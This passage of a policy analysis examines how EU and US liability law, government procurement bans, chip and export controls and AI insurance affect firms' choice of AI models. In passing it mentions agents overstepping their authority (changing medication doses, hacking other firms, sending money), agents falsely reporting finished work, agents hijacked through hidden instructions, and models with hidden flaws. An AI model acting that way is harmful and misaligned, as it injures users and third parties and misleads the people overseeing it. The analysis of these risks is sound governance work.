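The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI systems, whether a customer downloads it or uses it online. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Models already on sale in the EU by then, such as Kimi K3, stay under the 1985 rules, but a new application built on one of them is a new product.

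Suppose a German company downloads a free model from a Chinese developer and sells a medication app based on it. The app changes a user's dosage schedule without permission, and the user ends up in the hospital. The German company counts as the app's manufacturer and is liable even if the fault lies in the model. It would also count as the manufacturer if it put its own brand on an app that someone else built.

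The directive exempts a developer that released the model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. But it counts free products as commercial if they are part of a business, so a developer that gives its weights away and also sells access to the model might not qualify. Courts will have to settle this. Moonshot's license for Kimi K3 may also rule out the exemption, because it restricts some large companies, while the directive describes open-source software as software that anyone may use and modify.

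If a liable developer is based outside the EU, victims can also sue the importer or the developer's authorized representative. A company that substantially modifies a product and then sells it is treated as its manufacturer, and this could apply to a company that fine-tunes a model. That company can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it didn't change, but this may be hard when fine-tuning adjusts weights throughout the model.

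Victims normally have to prove that the product was defective and caused their injury. If the technology is so complex that proving this is excessively difficult, they only have to show that it is likely, and they don't have to explain how the AI system works. This removes some of the protection firms get when victims can't see how good a model is.

The directive addresses misaligned behavior fairly directly, since a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains responsible for the harm that behavior causes. The manufacturer also remains liable if an outsider exploits a weakness that made the product defective, such as one that lets the outsider take over an agent with a hidden instruction.

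A company can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The company's own knowledge doesn't matter, so it can't argue that it never read CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2. The defense might work for a failure that no known test could have found, although member states may limit it for some products.

The directive's biggest gap is in the kinds of harm it covers. Only individuals, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. It also excludes purely financial losses, privacy violations and discrimination. Under the directive, an insurer whose model wrongly rejects a customer's claim would owe the customer nothing, and a firm whose agent breaks into another company's systems would owe that company nothing.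 The customer or the other company may have rights under national law, but the directive itself doesn't change how much of these harms the firm has to bear.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault had caused a harm. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading center-right member argued that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member wanted the rules to also cover testing and development, which would matter for incidents like the Hugging Face breach.

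### US law and the bills in Congress

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new AI rules, but it is unclear whether those lawsuits would succeed. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents establish who has to pay for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a company must be. Because it is unclear who would have to pay, b is uncertain. The unclear standard of care also makes negligence a weaker incentive, because a firm can't know which tests would protect it, though a recognized audit might help.

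In one of the few decided cases, a Canadian tribunal in 2024 ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after its website chatbot gave wrong information about discounts for bereaved travelers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told customers. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a simple false statement rather than an agent acting on its own. But it suggests that a firm can't easily avoid liability by blaming its software for misleading a customer.

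Two proposals in Congress would divide the cost differently. One, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A firm whose agent attacks another company would bear more of the cost, and the threat of prison could deter managers of firms with few assets. However, Hawley's call for new AI rules put him at odds with the White House and much of the Republican Party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

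Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The act would affect buyers mainly through the price of the model. It could make developers with assets in the United States more careful, but it might also widen the price gap between their models and free ones from abroad.

### Who is left to sue

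If a firm uses a free model from a foreign developer, victims will usually find it easiest to sue the firm that built or ran the product. The table shows how liability might apply to each company involved. The US column is less certain because the law varies by state and courts have decided few cases.

| Who | Under the EU directive | In the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign developer | Exempt if the release was noncommercial; otherwise liable if the model was defective | Possible in principle, but a court needs jurisdiction and the victim may have to collect abroad |
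| Host that rents out the model | Possibly liable as importer, or as manufacturer if it changed the model substantially | Unsettled |
| Integrator that builds and sells the application | Liable as manufacturer, including for a defective model inside it | A likely target, since it chose the model and wrote its instructions |
| Business that uses the finished application | Usually not liable under the directive, but may be under national law | Possible if it was careless or its customers relied on what the application told them |

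If the model comes from a large developer in the same country, victims could also sue the developer, or the integrator could try to recover part of what it paid. Both are much harder if the developer is exempt, insolvent or out of reach of the courts. Liability therefore makes such developers' models more expensive to use, whether or not the models have been thoroughly tested. It also gives the integrator a strong reason to run its own tests, if it has enough assets to lose.

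The directive lets EU countries set up funds to compensate people when the liable company is insolvent or nobody is liable. These funds would help victims but wouldn't make companies more careful.

### What contracts and licenses cover

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. These promises do not cover a firm whose AI agent deletes a customer's files or sends money without permission.

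Vendors of closed models have commonly supplied the service "as is", under standard contracts that limit their liability to roughly a year's fees. If the firm in the base example could recover its full $1 million bill after a $100 million failure, that would cover 1% of the harm. At an extra risk of 0.5% a year, the right to recover the bill is worth $5,000 a year, which is small next to a saving of $800,000. A very large customer may be able to negotiate better terms.

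Open-weight licenses usually give firms even less protection. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache license. Both licenses provide the model without a warranty and disclaim liability for damage it causes. A closed model's contract offers much more protection in writing, but neither it nor these licenses normally protect a firm against misaligned behavior.

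A license or contract also doesn't stop a stranger from suing, because the stranger never agreed to it. In the EU, companies can't use contracts to escape liability to injured people under the directive. They can still try to leave other losses with their customers, as JPMorgan does with losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). ActuIA notes that the directive doesn't cover lost money, so it gives those customers no new claim.

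A host could sell the warranty or indemnity that an open-weight license lacks. The Apache license explicitly allows companies that redistribute the software to charge for either. A host with 100 customers like the firm in the base example could run the $100,000 tests once for all of them, at a cost of $1,000 per customer, if they used the model in similar ways. The host would also need enough assets to pay several customers at once if they suffered the same failure.

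## Procurement rules and government restrictions

Liability takes effect only after a failure, but a large customer can act earlier by refusing to buy products that contain certain models or come without certain tests. A firm can weigh the cost of liability against the savings from a cheaper model, but it can't use that model in products for a customer whose purchasing rules exclude it.

### When rules for public buyers affect private ones

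Suppose the firm in the base example sells software, and government agencies account for 10% of its AI use. If the agencies refuse products that contain the less-scrutinized model, the firm can still switch to that model for its private customers. Its saving, its quality losses and its share of the expected harm would each be 10% smaller, but switching would still cost $200,000 a year. The firm would gain $295,000 a year, minus the cost of maintaining two versions of the product.

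If a second version costs more than $295,000 a year, the firm will use one model for everyone. If its public contracts earn more than $295,000 a year in profit, it will keep the old model. Otherwise, it will drop the contracts and switch. A rule that covers a tenth of the firm's business can therefore determine which model the firm uses for the other nine-tenths. The rule has no such effect on a firm that sells nothing to the government or can maintain a second version cheaply.

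Purchasing rules also influence firms with too few assets for liability to deter, because those firms still want to keep their contracts. But how well the rules work depends on their criteria. If they exclude a model that is safer than the one a firm already uses, the firm still has to comply, and it gives up the saving from switching without any gain in safety.

### Green buildings in California

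There is fairly good evidence from construction that public purchasing can change a private market. Some Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, the US Green Building Council's standard for environmentally friendly design, but put no obligation on private developers. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) compared these cities over time with similar cities that had no such policy, and found that the policies also increased private use of LEED.

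Cities that adopt green policies may have residents who want green buildings anyway. Matching reduces that problem but can't remove differences that the data don't record.

The policies also led suppliers to invest in green-building expertise, according to NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*. This may have helped the effect spread, because an architect who has learned to meet the standard for a city library can meet it for a private office with less extra work.

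Something similar could happen with AI. If a public contract paid an application maker to build tests for rare failures, the company could run the same tests for its private customers at little extra cost. However, the cities could name a standard that architects already knew, while a government that wanted evidence about alignment properties would first have to decide what evidence to accept.

### The ban on Huawei equipment

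Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 bars US agencies from buying telecommunications equipment made by Huawei, ZTE and several other Chinese companies. It also bars agencies from contracting with firms that rely on this equipment in their own systems, even for work unrelated to the contract. A firm with one federal contract therefore can't comply just by selling the government a separate version of its product.

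The largest known costs come from a separate 2020 law that requires telecom networks to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment and reimburses some of them. The law's text on GovInfo cites Section 889 as one of the grounds for listing equipment as a security risk, so a purchasing rule for agencies helped determine what private networks had to replace.

In 2019 officials expected the replacement to cost $700 million, and by late 2020 they expected it to cost $1.9 billion, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In May 2024 the FCC (2024), which regulates the networks, put the cost at about $4.98 billion, of which Congress had provided $1.9 billion. Some of the increase came from expanding the program to larger networks and from inflation and supply problems, rather than from poor estimates. By then the FCC had identified at least 24,000 pieces of equipment at 8,400 locations.

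A similar ban on a language model should cost much less because firms wouldn't have to replace equipment on towers. But they would have to redo prompts, tests and approvals, and the cost would grow with every product that used the model before the ban.

The risk of a future ban can also discourage firms from switching now. In the base example, the firm spends $600,000 to switch and then gains $550,000 a year. If a customer bans the new model after one year, the firm has lost $50,000 and must pay to switch again. Firms with public-sector customers may therefore avoid some Chinese models that no rule covers yet.

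### Security certificates for defense suppliers

The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) sets up checks that contractors have taken the required measures to protect sensitive unclassified information and keep those measures in place throughout the contract. The program relies on evidence from these checks instead of naming companies. Some contractors may assess themselves, while others need an outside assessor.

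Fenwick's *A Contractor's Primer on New DoD Cybersecurity Certification Requirements* says the certification program will apply to an estimated 338,000 companies, including 230,000 small businesses, and will cover all the department's contracts by November 10, 2028. It is too early to tell whether certified contractors suffer fewer breaches.

DefenseScoop reports the proposed rule's cost estimates for the middle of the program's three levels. An outside certification would cost a small company nearly $105,000 over three years and a larger one about $118,000. A self-assessment would cost a small company over $37,000 and a larger one nearly $49,000. These estimates exclude the cost of the security measures themselves.

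The small company pays almost as much as the large one but has far less revenue to cover it. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, wrote to the Department of Defense about their concerns when the department proposed the CMMC rule (*DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule*, 2024).

An AI certificate at the same price would cost a small firm about $35,000 a year. For a firm a tenth the size of the one in the base example, that is 44% of the $80,000 it would save by using a cheaper model. The full-sized firm would pay about 5% of its saving. A government could reduce this cost by accepting tests that a developer or host runs once for all its customers, but those tests wouldn't cover the instructions and tools that each supplier adds.

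### Bans on DeepSeek

In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". It doesn't apply to private firms or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

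Other governments and agencies had acted earlier. South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 because they worried about data collection and leaks. The US Commerce Department and New York State banned it from government devices, and the Navy told its members not to use it, according to *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies* (Farrell, 2026).

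DHS's reasons for the order mostly concern data. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), DHS says that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the authorities broad access to private companies' systems, and that users' prompts could expose sensitive information. DHS adds that the company's iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities and that the models may contain malware or other security flaws.

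An agency that ran DeepSeek's weights on its own isolated computers would avoid the data problem, but the order bans that too. The possibility of hidden flaws is a better reason for such a broad ban, because testers can't rule out a flaw that appears only under conditions nobody has thought to test.

The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates, so it doesn't stop an agency from replacing a DeepSeek model with another Chinese one. More bans are plausible. In September, according to Bot Mutiny, US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting huge numbers of their answers.

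Agencies can ask for an exception within 60 days if, for example, removal would prevent critical work. The order is dated July 24, so if the 60 days began that day, they ended about four weeks before the public notice appeared.

The notice has had no obvious effect on private demand so far. A month after it, open-weight models still processed 78% of OpenRouter's tokens. But that figure covers open-weight models from all developers, and few of OpenRouter's customers are likely to sell to the US government.

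Rules that exclude suppliers can also affect developers that test extensively. The Defense Department removed Anthropic, which had the highest score in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, from its supply chain. A federal appeals court backed the decision under the same 2018 law that DHS used against DeepSeek. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* says the court read the law broadly, and that contractors may now be more careful about publicizing disputes with the department.

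### What US agencies now ask about behavior

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the US government, has a contract clause, in effect since October 19, 2026, that deals partly with how models behave. Contractors must make reasonable efforts to have a model answer factual questions accurately and indicate when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend a model at any time.

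Contractors also have seven days to report any material change that significantly weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful. This addresses a real problem, since retraining can make a model less safe without obvious signs. But a contractor that doesn't test each new version may not know it has anything to report.

Under these terms, the government can ask whether an agent honestly reports its own work. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that vendors must supply evidence of this before a sale, so whether agencies find out depends largely on which tests they run. Automated tests are better suited to checking factual answers and refusals than an agent's conduct during a long task.

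The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) says the clause overrides conflicting terms of service. Few private customers could insist on that. But the clause doesn't apply to models that contractors use only internally, so unlike Section 889, it leaves them free to run their own businesses on any model. This limits its effect on the private market.

The clause also contains rules about foreign ownership and control. Contractors don't have to pass these rules on to subcontractors for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Publishing only the weights isn't enough, and developers seldom publish training data, so few popular models qualify. Published data and code make a model easier to inspect, but they don't mean that anyone has tested how it behaves. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued that "obligations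 should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Nvidia makes money when people run models of any origin, but his argument is reasonable for data protection.

Rules about a supplier's identity and rules about a model's behavior miss different things:

| Situation | Rule that excludes a country or company | Rule that requires evidence about behavior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A domestic developer has published no safety tests | Allows the model | Excludes it until someone tests it |
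| A foreign model does well in independent tests | Excludes it | Allows it |
| A model sends confidential data to servers abroad | Prevents it for the excluded suppliers | Misses it unless the rule also covers hosting |
| A model has a hidden flaw that no known test triggers | Prevents it for the excluded suppliers | Misses it |
| A supplier retrains an approved model | Allows it | Misses the change unless the rule requires new tests |

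Rules based on a developer's nationality would not have excluded Grok 4, which went on sale in July 2025 without a published model card. A government worried about both espionage and badly behaved AI agents needs rules on safety testing as well as nationality.

### How a banned model can return inside a product

An agency that removes DeepSeek's app may still unknowingly use a DeepSeek model through a contractor's software. The contractor may not know either if it bought that component from another company. Product announcements don't always name the underlying model. Thomson Reuters' announcement of its legal model, for example, didn't name the Chinese model it was built on.

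The wording of the DHS order makes compliance harder. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026) quotes a BBC report that says "developed using" is unclear. The phrase could refer to a product that sends requests to a DeepSeek model while it runs, or to one whose code a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. The second kind of product may contain no model, in which case it couldn't send anyone's prompts to China, though its code could still have security flaws.

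Retrained models fall in between. A company can fine-tune DeepSeek's weights and sell the result under its own name, or train another model on DeepSeek's answers. The fine-tuned model may keep flaws from the original weights. The second model contains none of those weights but may have learned some of the same behavior. Agencies need to know whether the order covers each product, because the risks differ.

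The BBC report also warns that gateways could send agencies' requests to DeepSeek without the agencies knowing. It gives OpenRouter's default routing as an example, but this is weak evidence because the routing it describes picks a host for a model the customer has already chosen. The risk is greater with services that also choose the model, or with applications that hide the choice of model from the customer.

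GSA's clause says the main contractor must use its best efforts to vet subcontractors, collect their signed statements, keep records of the checks and report a material violation within 72 hours. The signed statements help if every company in the supply chain knows which model it uses. They would be more useful if they named the exact model version and its host, and if suppliers had to update them after each change.

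### Approved lists in private companies

Companies can set similar rules for themselves. They can limit employees to a list of approved models and use a questionnaire to ask vendors how they store data, who can see it and which security certificates they hold. A cloud provider's catalog is also a kind of approved list, because a firm that already has a contract with Amazon, Google or Microsoft can often use a model from the catalog without approving a new vendor.

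GitLab's published checks and OpenRouter's model pages have no heading for alignment properties. Most companies keep their lists and questionnaires private, so some may ask about these properties.

With little effort, a buyer could ask which version of the model the vendor tested for false reports of finished work, who ran the test, how many tasks it included and how often the model failed. A small customer might get no answer, but a vendor that wanted a large contract would have a reason to find out. The buyer would then have to judge the answer, and independent auditors and certificates could help with that.

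Private lists can also keep out good models. A buyer may not have time to review a small developer's well-behaved model, yet approve a famous company's new release because the previous version was on the list.

### US limits on remote use of chips

Governments can also affect firms' choices by limiting what developers can supply. Chinese developers can't freely import the most advanced American chips, so some rent them in data centers abroad. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a license if they go into data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries.

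The rule also requires licenses for shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around limits on the chips themselves. Whether the rule applies does not depend on how well a developer's models behave.

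An American host that runs downloaded Kimi K3 weights for American customers isn't providing computing to a Chinese company, so the remote-access rule shouldn't affect it. The rule also doesn't take away weights that firms already have. It is more likely to delay new models and make it harder for Chinese developers to run their own services abroad. Non-American hosts in the five added countries may also find chips harder to get, which could raise their prices.

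The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. Suppose each release is still six months behind the best closed models at launch. If releases then came every year instead of every six months, a customer would be 18 months behind just before the next release, rather than 12.

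Losing access to Chinese models would hardly affect a firm that uses AI to copy dates out of leases. A firm that wants a cheap coding agent might go back to an expensive one, or it might choose one of the cheaper closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic and keep part of the saving.

### China's draft export controls

China may also restrict the supply. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

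Firms could keep using the Chinese weights they have already downloaded, but their access to future models is less certain. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Even a simple procedure could delay a release, and the government could refuse permission for a developer's best model.

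If China blocked the release of a new model's weights but allowed API access, foreign firms could use the model only through the developer's own service. They would lose the competition between hosts that keeps prices low and would have to send their data to the developer. Outside testers would also depend on the developer for access, as they do with closed American models. The model might still be cheap, but buyers would probably know less about how it behaves.

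## Insurance that prices or excludes AI risk

An insurer that covers harm done by an AI model has a reason to find out how the model behaves, because it pays when the model does harm. It can then charge the firm for that risk every year, before anything goes wrong. Bans and export controls, by contrast, can apply to a model regardless of how well it behaves.

### How a premium could change the choice of model

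To assess the risk of an AI policy, an insurer would want to know which model the firm uses, what the model may do without approval and how it performed in tests. The insurer then sets a premium that covers expected losses, plus its own costs and profit. In the base example, the less-scrutinized model adds $500,000 a year of expected harm. Leaving aside the insurer's costs, an accurately priced policy covering all of that harm would cost $500,000 a year more, and the firm would lose $50,000 a year by switching to that model.

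The insurer can also lower the premium in return for precautions. If the firm runs the $100,000-a-year tests from the liability example, the extra premium falls to $200,000 and switching is profitable again. The insurer can inspect the test results or the agent's logs to check that the firm runs the tests, and it can refuse to cover a firm that won't cooperate.

Refusing to insure firms has a large effect if they can't operate without cover. In 2012 the United States and its European allies stopped most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off their liability insurance, which nearly all major oil ports require, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS adds that business customers routinely turn away suppliers who can't prove they are insured. If no law or customer requires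 AI cover, a firm that dislikes the premium can go without.

The effect also depends on what the policy covers and whether the insurer can tell the two models apart:

| Insurance | Extra premium for the new model | Firm's gain from switching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the firm bears 20% of the harm) | – | $350,000 |
| Covers what the firm legally owes, accurate price | $100,000 | $350,000 |
| Covers the full harm, accurate price | $500,000 | −$50,000 |
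| Covers the full harm, accurate price, with extra tests | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Same price for both models | $0 | $450,000 |

Liability insurance pays only what the firm owes. If victims recover a fifth of their losses, the insurer expects to pay out an extra $100,000 a year and adds that to the premium, so the firm switches as it would have without insurance. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state policy report, likewise argues that insurance without liability probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause. Compulsory insurance does help when a firm has too few assets to pay what it owes, because the insurer pays instead and includes that risk in the premium.

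If the insurer charges the same for both models, the firm no longer bears even its 20%, so it gains $100,000 a year more from switching than it would uninsured. Insurers call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care once someone else pays for the damage.

### Boilers and fires

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sold inspections and insurance together. Boilers often exploded at the time, and an inspector could find a corroded plate or a stuck safety valve before it killed anyone. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades, but better steel, state laws and a national boiler code from 1915 also helped. Owners who agreed to inspections may also have already been more careful, so it is hard to say how many explosions the insurers prevented.

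AI models are harder to inspect than physical equipment because nobody can spot flaws by looking at a model's weights the way an inspector can spot corrosion, and because the firm can replace the model the day after the inspection.

Fire insurers also paid for shared testing. In 1894, they backed the engineer William Merrill in setting up the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products for fire risk. Two years later, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model safety codes. These codes have no legal force until state and local governments adopt them, but insurers encourage adoption by grading how strictly each community enforces them and setting premiums to match, as CSIS explains. These efforts probably made buildings safer, though again it is hard to separate the insurers' effect from that of the laws.

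*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, traces the idea to Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurance rewarded safer building. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, so they have a commercial interest in the comparison.

### Do insurers really regulate?

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can do much of what a government regulator does, and sometimes do it better. They can charge for risk, require precautions, monitor customers and pay for research into what prevents accidents. An Institute for Law & AI blog post, written by someone who works at AIUC, gives the example of car insurers, which offer safety training and devices that monitor driving. Competition gives insurers a reason to do this well, because an insurer that reduces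 accidents can lower its premiums and win customers. It also keeps the savings on policies it has already sold.

Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, think insurers regulate much less than this account suggests, because they often lack the information or incentive to do so. An insurer can profit from a correctly priced risk without reducing it. If it spends $10 million finding out which AI tests predict accidents, its rivals can copy the answer. A strict insurer may also lose customers to one that asks fewer questions.

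The two accounts fit different markets. Underwriters Laboratories partly solved the copying problem because many insurers could use its results. Boiler inspectors could see the faults they were looking for. AI insurers don't yet have a shared laboratory or an easy way to see faults in AI models, so the pessimistic account probably describes their market better for now.

### Cyber insurance

The closest precedent for AI insurance is cyber insurance, which pays for losses from hacking and data breaches. The first policies appeared in the late 1990s with narrow cover and low limits. Insurers then excluded digital losses from their standard policies, and a separate market grew to cover them. The process took about 20 years, according to CSIS.

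Cyber insurers now send applicants long questionnaires about their security and charge less to firms with good safeguards. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* says these requirements have improved security practices across the economy and recommends the same approach for AI.

One common requirement is multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity as well as a password. It spread, but Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the former insurance executive Joerg Proeve, says that half the time, applicants who ticked "yes" on the form hadn't set it up properly. That figure is Proeve's impression rather than a measurement. Insurers began checking the answers independently only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021.

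Schwarcz and Wolff studied the record of cyber insurance for lessons about AI. According to CSIS's summary of their conclusions, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security, enforced their requirements inconsistently, and arguably helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransom payments.

Recent figures are consistent with the complaint about price competition. Cowbell's *Cyber Roundup 2026 Claims Report* (2026) cites data showing that US cyber premiums fell for the first time, to $9.14 billion, while claims rose 40%. S&P Global reports that insurers were offering more cover at lower prices, although insurers said they still turned down business that didn't pay enough. Cowbell, itself a cyber insurer, found that average ransom payments had dropped by about 44%. Better security may be part of the reason, but the drop doesn't show that insurers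 caused the improvement in security.

### Insurers write AI out of standard policies

Insurers have moved to exclude AI risk faster than they did cyber risk. Many US insurers use standard policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional generative AI exclusions for liability policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* lists what they remove. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. A second excludes only personal and advertising injury, and a third excludes bodily injury and property damage under a separate policy for products and finished work.

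The second form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), has one operative sentence, which removes cover for such injury "arising out of" generative AI. All three forms define generative AI as any trained model that can create content or responses, so the definition includes models regardless of how well they have been tested.

The insurer W.R. Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. According to CSIS, a firm could therefore lose its cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm.

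CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of requests by April. An insurer can file an exclusion without using it, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026, but these come from state filings, so they don't show how many customers have lost cover. An earlier article, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), notes that no "admitted" product (one sold under state-approved terms) replaced the coverage that the exclusions removed.

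Some customers may not have noticed that their insurance no longer covers AI risk. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that many companies have lost this cover, even though most haven't bought AI-specific policies, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risk.

Most AI risk still seems to sit in policies that neither include nor exclude it, which insurers call silent cover. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, by Rosanes, cites a 2026 report that AIUC wrote with researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers. The report estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in conventional policies. AIUC has an interest in this finding because it sells an alternative to those policies, but the finding is plausible, since most of the policies are older than the agents. It is often unclear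 whether these policies would pay. CSIS reports that after the Hugging Face incident, a review with input from about 700 security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what an agent does on its own.

CSIS warns that exclusions could slow the adoption of AI, because many businesses treat activities they can't insure as forbidden. But exclusions do little to steer firms toward better-tested models. A firm whose policy excludes all generative AI pays for its own losses whichever model it picks, so the first row of the table applies, and switching gains it $350,000. If the firm can't pay for the harm it causes, its victims may get nothing.

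### Specialist policies and AIUC-1

A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI risk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports coverage limits of $2 million to $50 million and annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars. The largest policy would cover half of the $100 million failure in the base example.

| Insurer | What it covers | How it judges the risk |
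| --- | --- | --- |
| Munich Re | An AI system that falls below an agreed level of accuracy | Evaluates the system |
| Armilla | Claims by others over AI errors, outputs and agents' actions | Technical evaluation, governance documents, data on lawsuits and incidents |
| AIUC | AI agents certified under its AIUC-1 standard | Simulated attacks and quarterly outside tests |
| Testudo | Firms that use other companies' generative AI | Data on AI lawsuits |

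*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The paper finds that specialist insurers emphasize different risks, so a firm could buy an "AI policy" and still lack cover for the failure it worries about most. The comparison relies on public materials, often marketing pages, and the paper warns that a contract may cover less than the advertisement suggests.

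Rules on who can buy cover also matter for model choice. Before its launch, Testudo planned to turn down companies that customize a foundation model, according to Independent Agent. A company like Harvey, which retrained Kimi K3, would not have qualified, while a firm that rented a less-scrutinized model without changing it might have. By contrast, the insurer AXA XL offers AI cover to companies that develop or deploy their own models but not to users of services such as ChatGPT, according to CSIS.

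AIUC ties its insurance to testing most closely. Its standard, AIUC-1, combines the US government's framework for managing AI risk, the EU's AI Act and a catalog of known attacks on AI systems, and adds auditable requirements for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). An agent goes through thousands of simulated attacks before AIUC offers cover (Insurance Thought Leadership), and outside testers repeat the evaluation every quarter (CSIS). The voice company ElevenLabs is one policyholder. In August 2026, Lovable became the first coding-agent platform to earn the certificate, which comes with cover from the Lloyd's of London market (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*).

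A certificate like this could affect the choice of model even if the premium doesn't depend on it. An application maker whose cheap model repeatedly failed the simulated attacks would fail the evaluation and lose both the insurance and the customers who require it. Simulated attacks detect weak security better than they detect an agent that misreports its work when nobody is attacking it. AIUC also both writes the standard and sells the policies. It has a reason to be strict because it loses money when a certified agent fails, but it earns nothing from companies it turns away. Certificates in other industries also raise the problem of how far buyers can rely on such audits.

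### Does any insurer charge by model?

No insurer is publicly known to charge different prices for different models, such as Claude and DeepSeek, in the same application, though some may, since insurers keep their pricing methods private. For technology companies buying standard cover with an AI add-on, the premium depends on revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, according to Insurance Thought Leadership. According to Proeve, nobody has publicly shown how to set a price from a model's test results.

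The insurer Cowbell seems to come closest to pricing AI risk. It has added three AI scores to its customer risk ratings. One reflects how often a model invents facts, how well it resists manipulation and how much the application depends on outside suppliers. Cowbell collects some of this information continuously through software connected to the customer's systems, but it doesn't say how a score changes the premium. In November 2026 it also launched an AI-agent liability policy for small and medium-sized firms (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

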